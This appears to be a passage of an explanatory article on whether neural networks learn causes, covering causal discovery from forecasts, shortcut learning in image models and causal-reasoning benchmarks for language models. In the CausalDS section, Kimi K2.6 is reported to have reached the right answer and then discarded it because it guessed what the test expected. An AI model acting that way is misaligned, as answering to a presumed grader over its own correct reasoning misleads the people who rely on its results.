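The order of events helps, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. Suppose that in the panel with two lamps, the right lamp always responds one minute late. If the left lamp's state predicts the right lamp's state a minute later, the right lamp can't be controlling the left. But a hidden coin could still be setting the left lamp now and the right lamp a minute later. The theorem therefore needs four main assumptions:

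- **No harmful hidden causes.** Once a variable's recorded direct causes are known, any unrecorded influences on it are unrelated to the other recorded variables.
- **No instant effects.** Every effect takes at least one time step.
- **A long enough window.** The network's input goes back far enough to include every direct cause.
- **Faithfulness.** No effects cancel exactly.

Let Y be the variable to predict and x an earlier value of some variable. Wang and colleagues define

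H = E[ (∂ log p(Y | past) / ∂x)² ]

which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities for Y respond to a small change in x while the rest of the past stays the same. Under the assumptions, x is a direct cause of Y if and only if H is greater than zero. If the noise follows a bell curve of constant width, H is just the average squared slope of the regression function divided by the variance of the noise. An ordinary regression then gives the causal graph.

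The barometer example shows how much the method depends on its assumption about hidden causes. If the household records the needle and the storms but not the air pressure that causes both, a good forecast depends strongly on the needle, and the method draws an arrow from the needle to the storm. If the household also records the pressure, the needle adds nothing to the forecast and the arrow disappears. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that records of the needle and storms alone can't show that the arrow is false.

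The paper's title is therefore misleading. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the proof applies to any method that fits the conditional probabilities well enough, not only to transformers, and a simple convolutional network did about as well as a transformer in many of their tests. The proof builds on Granger causality, a test of whether one series helps to predict another, which economists have used since 1969 and which White and Lu linked to structural causal models in 2010. Wang and colleagues add the faithfulness assumption, which makes the match between prediction and causation exact, and a practical way to extract the graph from a trained network.

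That method worked well in simulations with 10 to 50 variables and 50,000 to a million observations. It matched or beat established methods overall and improved with more data. The transformer added false links when some variables were hidden, and its accuracy fell as more were hidden. It also added false links when there were instantaneous effects. Passing the transformer's graph to a conventional method designed for hidden causes corrected many of the errors.

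On benchmarks based on real air quality, traffic and medical data, the transformer scored 0.87, 0.70 and 0.72. The score is the chance that the method ranks a true link above a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. A small two-layer network scored 0.91, 0.63 and 0.87. Wang and colleagues also tried Chronos-2, a large network already trained to forecast many kinds of time series. It forecast simulated data well without further training, but its causal graph was less accurate, and Wang and colleagues don't consider such networks ready for practical use in finding causes.

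As a further check, they changed each input to the trained transformer and measured the effect on its prediction. The effects correlated strongly with the sensitivities from which they had derived the graph. But they intervened only on the network's input, not on the system that produced the data, and changing the input could also change the prediction of a network that had learned only correlations.

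### From small simulations to large models

Most of these experiments leave out what makes causal inference hard in practice. The simulated orbits have no measurement error, and no unrecorded body disturbs the planets. A network that recovers forces from such data might still confuse causes with correlations in hospital records. The orbit network's failure also doesn't show that a large language model would fail, because a language model's training text includes Newton's law.

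The tests also require researchers to know in advance what to look for. An inductive bias probe requires a definition of the state, and a linear readout requires a target quantity. Researchers can supply these for Othello, but nobody has a complete list of the variables that determine a patient's health or a country's economy. Even when researchers know the true mechanism, a network may have found a different description that works equally well. A researcher who looked only for forces in the long-context network of Liu and colleagues would have missed the ellipses.

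Vafa and colleagues ran a small experiment on three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a star, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the others. Most predictions were poor across the five solar systems tested. But the prompt called the numbers "outcomes" and never mentioned force, so a model that had learned Newton's law could have failed because it didn't recognise that the law applied.

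## Image models tested under changed conditions

Nobody knows the equations that produce real photographs, but researchers can change one thing in a photograph, such as the background, and test whether a network still recognises the subject.

Ordinary training can favour the wrong feature even when it works perfectly. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and the training set contains equal numbers of each. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of the photographs. The animal's shape, as well as the network can measure it, indicates the right answer in 90%, and errors in the two cues are independent. The cues disagree in 14% of photographs, and the background is right in 68% of those. The best predictor therefore always follows the background, which makes it right 95% of the time, and shape affects only its confidence. If the background matches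 the animal in only 5% of photographs taken elsewhere, the same predictor scores 5% there, while one that used only shape would still score 90%.

### Shortcuts in photographs

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues grouped many failures of this kind under the name shortcut learning. In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when position no longer indicated the shape.

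Shape, position and the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures, so the network's inductive bias determined which one it used, and no test on similar pictures could show which that was. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have learned to rely on position, because it responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever it appears. They add that animals also take shortcuts, citing rats that seemed to tell a maze's walls apart by colour but were smelling the paint.

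Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, measured the problem with camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. They trained a network on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest and tested it there and at nine new places in the region.

| Pictures | Error at familiar places | Error at new places |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19% | 41% |
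| Cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

The overall mix of species was similar in both sets of places, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. Cropping out most of the background more than halved the errors, which suggests the background was a large part of the difficulty. But the network still made more than twice as many errors at the new places, perhaps because the lighting and camera angle had changed too.

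### Looking for features that stay reliable

Comparing photographs from two places can reveal a shortcut that pooling them would hide. Suppose half the cow and camel photographs come from a country where the background matches the animal 98% of the time, and half from one where it matches 92% of the time. Shape identifies the animal correctly 90% of the time in both countries, so it is less accurate than background, but its relationship to the answer doesn't change.

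Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a training method, known as IRM, that favours such stable features. It minimises

Σ [ Rₑ(f) + λ (dRₑ(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

where the sum runs over the countries, Rₑ is the average loss in country e, f is the network's output before its conversion to a probability, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large if scaling the output up or down would improve the predictions in one country. A network that followed the background would incur it, because the network ought to be more confident in the first country and less confident in the second.

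Arjovsky and colleagues connect stability to causation with a small structural causal model:

- X₁ = noise with variance σ²
- Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of it. Ordinary regression predicts Y as 0.09X₁ + 0.91X₂ when σ² is 10, and as 0.05X₁ + 0.95X₂ when σ² is 20. Most of the weight is on the effect because it has less noise, but the weights depend on the conditions. If somebody sets X₂ to a million, the first formula predicts more than 900,000, although Y hasn't changed. A regression on X₁ alone has a slope of 1 in both cases and isn't affected by the intervention.

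They tested IRM on handwritten digits that a network had to classify as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. The digit's colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87% accuracy on the training sets and 17% on the test set, while IRM gave 71% and 67%. Fokoué based the simulation with shapes and colours on this experiment.

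The success did not carry over to other tests. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight methods designed for new conditions, one of which was IRM. The comparison used seven image collections and 45,900 trained networks. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

Choosing settings such as λ is one difficulty. The table shows average accuracy on the coloured digits, with each of the three sets used in turn as the test set.

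| Images used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held back from the training conditions | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| From each training condition in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| From the test conditions | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM was clearly better only when the researchers chose its settings using images from the test conditions, which wouldn't be available if those conditions were unknown. Ordinary training assumes that everything will stay the same. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that every method assumes that something will stay the same, and that nobody can test this assumption in advance.

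Later work has mostly confirmed their result. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that a network can nearly meet IRM's requirement in training and still behave like an ordinarily trained network if the new conditions are different enough. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still calls the strength of ordinary training on pooled data a puzzle. It cites ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training that beat all the recent specialised methods on the same collections.

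### Larger models and more data

CLIP, an influential early vision-language model, still depended on backgrounds after training on 400 million pairs of pictures and captions from the web. To classify a picture, it converts the picture and several descriptions into lists of numbers and picks the description whose list is most similar to the picture's. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised waterbirds 88% of the time against water and 70% against land.

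Average accuracy can hide such gaps, and ordinary training can even widen them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that is wrong 30% of the time everywhere with one that is never wrong in half of the places but wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training picks the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup of cases where the model does worst.

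Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 publicly available models with 63 million to 3.6 billion weights. The training sets ranged from 13 million to 12.8 billion pictures. They used three tests:

- **ImageNet** measures general accuracy with photographs in 1,000 categories.
- **CelebA** asks whether a celebrity's hair is blonde. Gender is the misleading cue, and blonde men are usually the worst group.
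- **UrbanCars** asks whether a car is a city type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The pictures are composites with two misleading cues, the background and a nearby object. In one of the eight groups, a country car appears on a city street next to something like a traffic light.

They then calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

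| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were generally more accurate on ImageNet but not on the worst group in UrbanCars. Two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on that group. Random guessing would have scored 50%, since there are only two possible answers.

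Larger models also tend to differ from smaller ones in ways other than size, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. Larger models were 2.6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet on average, but their worst-group accuracy was 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with worst-group accuracy rising in 12 of 26 comparisons and falling in 13. In one series of four models of increasing size, it went from 73% to 49%, then to 70% and 78%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that increasing model size is an unreliable remedy than that it is harmful.

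The results within UrbanCars show a clearer pattern. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when both cues agreed with the type of car, but 0.16 when both disagreed. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models are better at using the context, which helps only when the context is right.

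The quality of the data seemed to matter too. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion pictures averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the 25-point gap to filtering alone, but the two averages cover different kinds of model. Their results for more similar models are mixed. They compared base-size CLIP models with the same patch size, each trained on a different set of 400 million pictures. Worst-group accuracy was 66% with a loosely filtered set, and 71% and 51% with two curated sets. Curation can therefore help or hurt, presumably depending on which pictures it removes.

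The finding about size also depends partly on how one measures reliance on a shortcut. With a different set of descriptions, the correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.19. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at ranking pictures of the right object above misleading ones. The two studies used different pictures, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that worst-group accuracy depends on where a model sets the cutoff between two answers, while a ranking doesn't. For example, a model that ignored the background entirely but called most cars "country" would have a very low worst-group accuracy. Some of the large models may have the right information but a badly placed cutoff.

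### Shortcuts nobody was looking for

Tests such as UrbanCars only cover shortcuts that somebody has already thought of, and some shortcuts are invisible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that networks pick up faint traces of the camera and of JPEG compression, the usual way of shrinking image files. These traces carry information about what a picture shows because people photograph different things differently. In a large collection of web pictures, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

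To test whether such correlations cause the sensitivity, the team created their own by randomly assigning each ImageNet category one of 22 compression settings and recompressing the training pictures. In different versions of the data, between 0% and 100% of the pictures received their category's setting, and the rest received a random one. The stronger the correlation, the more a picture's compression affected the network's answer. With strong correlations, accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures recompressed by the same process as the training data, so testing only on the latter would have made relying on compression look like an improvement.

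The network also got better at detecting resizing and identifying the make of the camera, although the team had manipulated only compression. Randomly blurring training pictures, changing their colours and turning some grey made a network less sensitive to many of these traces. In an experiment with the original ImageNet pictures, this raised accuracy on sketches from 26% to 30%. Sensitivity to such traces can also be useful, because it helps networks detect AI-generated images.

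For visible associations, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, developed a search that doesn't need a list of suspects:

1. Another model writes a caption for every picture in a collection.
2. A language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions.
3. The model under investigation ranks the pictures by how well they match a word.
4. The program checks which objects and descriptions are more or less common among the top pictures than in the whole collection.

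When the word was "good" and the pictures were faces, one model ranked smiling faces too highly. The captions may be biased themselves, but this needn't reverse the result. If the captioning model mentions a smile in a fraction α of the pictures that contain one and a fraction β of those that don't, then

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

If α is 60% and β is 10%, a true excess of 30 percentage points would appear as 15. The formula assumes that α and β are the same for the top pictures as for the rest.

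Of 15 associations that the method found in one collection of faces and could check in another, 14 had the same direction in both. Sixteen of the extracted descriptions were enough to predict fairly well which pictures would rank in the top 5%, with an average score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But these results are correlations too. For example, a model might favour smiling faces because they tend to be better lit. For smiles, the team went beyond correlation by removing the corresponding direction from the model's representation, which brought the proportion of smiling faces back in line with the collection. The method also can't find anything that a caption wouldn't mention, such as a compression setting, and people still have to judge whether an association is harmful.

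### Whether ordinary accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift

Comparisons of many models provide the best evidence against a pessimistic view of these failures. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that models with higher accuracy under ordinary conditions usually have higher accuracy after a distribution shift. The relationship held for wildlife photographs, satellite images and several variants of standard tests, across different model designs, amounts of data and lengths of training. If it held everywhere, engineers could make models more robust just by making them more accurate under ordinary conditions.

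The cow and camel example shows how this can happen. Suppose a better network can also measure the shape of the animal's head, a second shape cue that is right 90% of the time and goes wrong independently of the other cues. When both shape cues disagree with the background, the network now follows the shape cues. Its accuracy rises from 95% to 98% in training, and from 5% to 82% when the background matches only 5% of the time. It would reach 90% in both settings if it ignored the background and guessed whenever the two shape cues disagreed with each other, but it still uses the background to break those ties.

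But every model's accuracy can drop sharply even when the two accuracies are correlated, and they aren't always correlated. Miller and colleagues found a weaker correlation for images of tissue and for some artificial distortions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data together with irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, so that the models that do best under ordinary conditions do worst after the shift. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and worst-group accuracy was also weak, at 0.27, in UrbanCars, where there are several misleading cues.

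Broader training data can help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models on examples of many different spurious correlations. As the share of such examples grew, both models got better at handling kinds of spurious correlation they had not seen in training, but worse at ordinary pictures.

These results refute the claim that a network trained on correlations can't improve outside its training conditions. But someone using a model may still not know which kind of shift to expect. Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that they fail when subgroups in the data involve strong spurious correlations, which is when a warning would be most useful.

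### Shifts and causal knowledge

A network's accuracy can drop even if the network didn't rely on a shortcut. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region partly because the cameras there photograph species absent from the training data. Knowledge of cause and effect wouldn't enable a network to name a species it was never trained on.

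Even tests designed to expose shortcuts can mislead. CounterAnimals compares photographs of animals in their usual surroundings with photographs of the same kinds of animal in unusual ones. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model examined was more than 5 percentage points less accurate on the unusual photographs. For two of the models, the gaps were about 10 and 6 points, and they hardly changed with OCCAM, a method that separates the animal from its background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the difference mainly to unusual viewpoints, animals that appear larger or smaller, and confusion between similar species. A network could have trouble with all of these even if it did not use the background.

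Conversely, a network can pass a test under changed conditions while relying on a shortcut. In experiments with coloured digits, *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) found that standard methods kept high accuracy when the link between colour and label changed in strength but not direction, and failed when the direction reversed. Richens and Everitt's theorem allows an onlooker to infer a causal model only from good decisions under a wide range of interventions, and no test described here covers such a range.

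A stable feature needn't be a cause either. A cow has its shape because it is a cow, so a network that recognises cows by their shape is relying on an effect, just as a network that forecasts storms from a barometer relies on an effect of air pressure. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the picture can also be seen as a cause of the label, because the network is predicting a label that somebody chose after looking at the picture. People in different countries would label the same picture in much the same way, which may be why ordinary training works so well for recognising objects when the data are varied enough. The argument doesn't apply when the label comes from somewhere else, as when a network predicts the result of a biopsy from an X-ray.

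## Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Language models learn about causes largely from what people have written, which is why Pearl stopped applying the ladder's restrictions to them in 2023. A model might repeat causal statements from its training text, or it might work out answers to questions that nobody has written about. Familiar questions can't distinguish between these possibilities, because both can produce the same answers.

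### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models repeat causal claims found in their training text. One of their examples is the effect of altitude on temperature. A scientist could collect readings from towns and mountains and infer, with some added assumptions, that altitude affects temperature and not the other way round. Anyone else can read this in an encyclopedia, and a language model also learns it from text, without seeing the readings.

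To express this in Pearl's terms, they use two structural causal models. One describes the physical world:

temperature = f(altitude, U)

The second model describes what people write about the world, so its variables are statements and questions. The question "Does altitude affect temperature?" and the statement that mountains are colder tend to occur together because the same physical fact, a confounder, causes both. Their link is an ordinary correlation, which a network can learn by predicting the next word. The network can still use it to answer a question about an intervention, namely what would happen to the temperature if somebody moved a thermometer up a mountain. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a meta structural causal model, one whose observational data can be used to answer questions about interventions in another model.

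Their formal example is about chocolate and Nobel prizes, which are correlated across countries. In a simplified version, half of all countries are wealthy. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is wealthy and a coin toss comes up heads, and it wins many prizes if it is wealthy and a second coin comes up heads. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate win many prizes, but if every country were made to eat a lot, only 25% would. A network trained on national statistics would learn the 50% figure. A network also trained on text saying that chocolate has no effect on prizes could give the right answer, 25%, which is the overall share of countries that win many.

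Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contained the relevant causal fact and repeating it reduced the loss. This would also explain why the models are sometimes wrong, since people also write false things about causes. The conjecture is hard to test directly because, as they acknowledge, identifying the process that produced the causal facts in the training text is probably infeasible.

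"Causal Parrots" tested models that are now very old. One set of 20 questions, such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", used chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 answered 45% correctly and GPT-4 answered all of them, though an earlier version of the paper was already online and may have been in GPT-4's training data. Another set included six questions about made-up things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. GPT-3 got none of them right and GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4's training data can't have included what a Quab causes, but it may well have included the general fact that causes form chains.

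Worked examples in the prompt raised the scores, but a higher score did not always indicate better causal reasoning. With four examples, Meta's OPT went from 20% to 80% on the chains. However, the examples also strongly biased it toward giving the same answer every time, and answering "yes" to every question would have scored 75%.

### Testimony and new structures

People also learn most causal facts from testimony. Few people who know that mountains are cold have compared thermometer readings, and Zečević and colleagues note that people recall such facts. Learning a causal fact from text therefore can't disqualify a language model from knowing it. Zečević and colleagues distinguish knowing a causal fact from understanding it, and expect only understanding to generalise. A practical test of understanding is therefore whether a model can handle causal structures it has not read about.

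A model could also recite something more general than a fact, such as a method. A student who has learned that a certain kind of exam question calls for a certain formula can answer new questions of that kind without understanding the formula, but will go wrong when a question only looks familiar. To detect this, a test has to reword the same problem, or change the problem while keeping it similar on the surface. Low scores alone don't show that a model is reciting, because a problem can be hard for other reasons, such as noisy data or a long calculation.

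### The first benchmarks

In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023), Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly picked the cause in 97% of a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs, 13 percentage points better than the best existing algorithm. GPT-4 also scored 92% on multiple-choice questions about counterfactuals.

The algorithms had to infer the direction from measurements, whereas GPT-4 received only the names of the variables, such as altitude and temperature in the collection's first pair. The result shows that GPT-4 contained a lot of knowledge about causes, which is useful to a researcher who needs a first draft of a causal graph, but it doesn't show whether the model reached its answers by reasoning or recall. Zečević and colleagues also question some of the official answers. One pair is the week when a cow's milk was measured and the milk's protein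 content. The collection's creators don't guarantee that all their answers are right.

Two other benchmarks from 2023 made recall of facts less useful. CLadder, by Jin, Chen and colleagues, has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three levels of the ladder. Each question describes a causal graph in words and gives the necessary probabilities. For example, a question might give the rate of good sleep for each combination of exercise and supplement use, along with the share of people who exercise, and ask whether the supplement helps. GPT-4 got 62% right, and 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a causal analysis. Guessing would get about 50%. Some questions use made-up words, so knowledge of the world doesn't help with them. But every question can be answered from the information given, so CLadder doesn't test whether a model notices when the information is insufficient.

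Corr2Cause, by Jin, Liu and colleagues, tests whether language models can work out what follows from a list of correlations. Suppose that A and B both correlate with C but not with each other, and that there are no hidden variables and no effects that cancel exactly. Then A and B must both be causes of C, because if C caused either of them, A and B would correlate. The variables are just letters, so there are no facts about them to recall.

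The 17 models tested did little better than guessing. They were graded by F1 score, which combines how many of a model's "yes" answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. A perfect model scores 100, GPT-4 scored 29, and the best model scored 33. Training on the same kind of problem raised the score of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, to 95. Its score then fell to 55 when the researchers reworded the questions, and to 68 when they kept the wording but replaced A with Z, B with Y and so on. Neither change affects the right answers, so RoBERTa had learned to recognise something about the form of the questions. These drops are much stronger evidence of recitation than GPT-4's low score.

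### Exams built from new causal systems

Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, avoid reusing published questions by generating new ones:

1. A program draws a causal graph, starting from standard shapes such as a chain or a confounder and sometimes joining several together.
2. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story about them. Automated checks compare the story with the graph.
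3. The program chooses equations and uses them to produce a table of data. It may leave out some variables or replace them with noisy measurements.
4. It sets tasks at all three levels of the ladder and calculates the right answers from the graph and equations, which it keeps hidden.

The model under test gets the story and the data. It can write and run its own code but has no internet access. If an effect is not identifiable, the right response is to abstain.

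In one story, farmers receive a subsidy for irrigation. They irrigate if the subsidy is large enough and their subsoil is permeable. Irrigation increases erosion, permeable subsoil reduces it, and nobody has measured the subsoil. Economists call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only through irrigation and is unrelated to the subsoil, which is the hidden confounder.

An instrument can be used to estimate the effect on some farms, but not the average effect on all farms. Suppose that a lottery decides which farms get a subsidy, and that nobody irrigates without it. Erosion averages 3 tons per hectare on farms without the subsidy and 4 tons on farms with it. Only half of the subsidised farms irrigate, so irrigation must add an average of 2 tons on those. The other half don't irrigate even with the subsidy, so we can't tell from the data what irrigation would do to them. The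 average effect on all farms would be 1 ton if irrigation added nothing on those farms, and 6 tons if it added 10.

In all three attempts, seven of the twelve models wrongly treated the average effect as identifiable. Claude Opus 4.8 did so by assuming that the effects were linear, which isn't stated in the story. Kimi K2.6 worked out the right answer and then rejected it, reasoning that "the question likely comes from a course or dataset" that expected the other answer. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time. Gemini began with the same mistake as the others but corrected itself after noticing that the story ruled out a linear relationship.

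The table gives results for seven models on the realistic exam, whose mix of problems is based partly on published studies. The exam has 100 tasks, and each model took it three times.

| Model | All pass-or-fail tasks | Tasks with an answer | Abstention tasks | Median numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 96.3% | 95.8% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 100% | 60.4% | 0.186 |
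| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 88.9% | 72.5% | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 98.0% | 48.0% | 0.149 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 96.4% | 45.8% | 0.080 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 82.5% | 52.1% | 0.103 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 96.3% | 34.4% | 0.099 |

Most models were nearly perfect on questions that had an answer, and differed mainly in whether they identified the questions that had none. The twelve models extracted the causal graph from the story perfectly in 606 of 612 attempts, so that step was not an obstacle.

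GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.1% represents 98 correct answers out of 102, on 34 pass-or-fail tasks. Leban and colleagues set the proportion of unidentifiable effects by hand, and it is much higher than in the published studies they used as a model, where nearly all effects are identifiable. Their grading is also strict. For the panel with two lamps, the observations only give a range for the effect of forcing the left lamp on. A statistician might reasonably report that range, but in this exam it would be graded as a failure to abstain.

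Tasks didn't get steadily harder at higher levels of the ladder. GLM 5.3 passed 100% of the pass-or-fail tasks about association, 45% of those about interventions and 90% of those about counterfactuals. Its failures on interventions were all on tasks that had no answer, where it should have abstained. The ladder ranks questions by the information they require, not necessarily by how difficult they are for a model that has that information.

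### The hard exam

The hard exam has 200 tasks, most with very noisy measurements. Leban and colleagues rank models by a combined score that includes the quality of each model's numerical answers.

| Model | Rank | Pass-or-fail tasks | Median numerical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 1 | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 85.4% | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 83.9% | 0.140 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 90.4% | 0.155 |
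| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 | 65.2% | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 69.0% | 0.437 |

GPT-6 Astra again had the best pass rate, and it abstained correctly on every unidentifiable effect in all three runs. It came fourth because of its confidence intervals. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, but all the models' intervals did so less often. Three quarters of the intervals that missed were centred close to the true value but too narrow. The models misjudged uncertainty in these cases, which is little evidence of whether they recite.

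The numerical errors can look better than they are. For an estimated effect, the error is

|estimate − true effect| / (1 + |true effect|)

In one task the true effect was −0.121. Claude Fable 5.1 estimated −0.017, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.013, and called the effect "essentially null". It missed 86% of the effect, but its error was only 0.09 because the error measure is lenient when effects are small. All eight leading models gave intervals that missed the true value every time in this task, apparently because measurement noise had hidden most of the effect.

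Claude Fable 5.1's two pass rates aren't directly comparable because refusals were handled differently in each exam. In the realistic exam, its provider's safety system refused some tasks, and the graders counted these as failures. Before compiling the hard exam, Leban and colleagues tested 686 candidate stories on the model and removed the 67 that triggered a refusal. This partly explains the model's rise from fifth place to second.

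The two most common reasoning errors are more informative about recitation. Across both exams, 59% of reasoning failures were claims that an unidentifiable effect was identifiable, mostly in stories with an instrument. Another 19% were claims that an identifiable effect was unidentifiable, mostly in stories like the earlier one about diet, sodium and blood pressure, where there is a hidden confounder but a measured variable between cause and effect makes the effect identifiable. On the hard exam, the average pass rate for such stories was 41%, with GPT-6 Astra passing 87% and Gemma 4 26B passing 4%. A model would make both mistakes if it had learned to associate instruments with identifiable effects and hidden confounders with unidentifiable ones. GPT-6 Astra rarely made either mistake. Most of its failures on pass-or-fail tasks were wrong signs for effects it had correctly recognised as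 identifiable.

This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra does more than repeat causal facts, since the particular systems didn't exist before the exam. But textbooks cover both the shapes from which the program builds its graphs and the methods for analysing them. On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra passed all the tasks with a single instrument or confounder, but only 79% of those in which the program had joined one extra piece to a graph and 84% of those in which it had joined two. Unfamiliar combinations may be harder for it, but the joined graphs also came with a different mix of tasks, which could explain the difference.

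### The same problem in a different story

Leban and colleagues also tested directly whether the story affects the answer. They wrote four versions of each of ten problems, changing the variable names and the subject but keeping the same graph and numbers. A model that works from the graph and numbers should give the same answer to all four.

| Model | Problems where the story made some difference | Problems where it made a large difference |
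|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In some of the problems with numerical answers, Kimi K2.6's four estimates agreed to at least ten digits. In a problem where the effect was identifiable despite a hidden confounder, both models abstained in the same two stories and attempted an answer in the other two. This is unlikely to be chance, so something in those two stories probably made the effect seem unidentifiable.

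In another problem, the effect was not identifiable, and Qwen answered correctly for three of the four stories. The fourth story was about wildfires, with a rain gauge and a satellite as two imperfect measures of rainfall. There, Qwen answered that the effect was identifiable and gave an argument that resembled a real statistical method for using two such measures. The method requires further assumptions, which Qwen's answer did not state or check.

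This is the same kind of test as rewording the Corr2Cause questions, and the results are much better, especially for Kimi. However, only two models were tested, with one attempt at each version. GPT-6 Astra was not tested, so its consistency across stories is unknown, although its pass-or-fail answers were very consistent when it repeated the same exam.

### Open-ended counterfactuals

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a set of 220 questions such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" The questions come from websites including Quora and xkcd's What If, and they have no hidden equations and no single right answer. About half are about science and technology, and most of the rest are about history and society.

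Each answer's final score is the average of a process score and a rubric score. For the process score, a program splits the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever the answer presents one claim as leading to another. The score is the percentage of these arrows that the text of the answer clearly supports. For the rubric score, a grader checks the answer against a list of requirements for that question, such as keeping to the premise and covering the main mechanisms.

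| Model | Process score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

GPT-5.5's 64.62% is a process score, which measures how clearly an answer sets out its causal links, not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Wang and colleagues say that the score can't establish whether those links hold in the real world. A clearly explained answer could therefore score well even if its causal claims are false.

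GPT-5.4, another language model from the same company as the winner, drew the arrows and did all the grading. Its final scores correlated at 0.83 with those of human graders, compared with 0.94 between the human graders, so they are informative but not interchangeable with human judgement. Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the results don't establish a limit on what current models can do.

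They also examined why some answers were poor, with a final score below 60. The most common fault in every model was a missing or unsupported step between cause and effect, which occurred in 49% of GPT-5.5's poor answers and 60% to 70% of the other models'. Another fault was drifting from the premise, for example by again assuming that smartphones exist. This occurred in 15% of GPT-5.5's poor answers and 30% to 39% of the others'.

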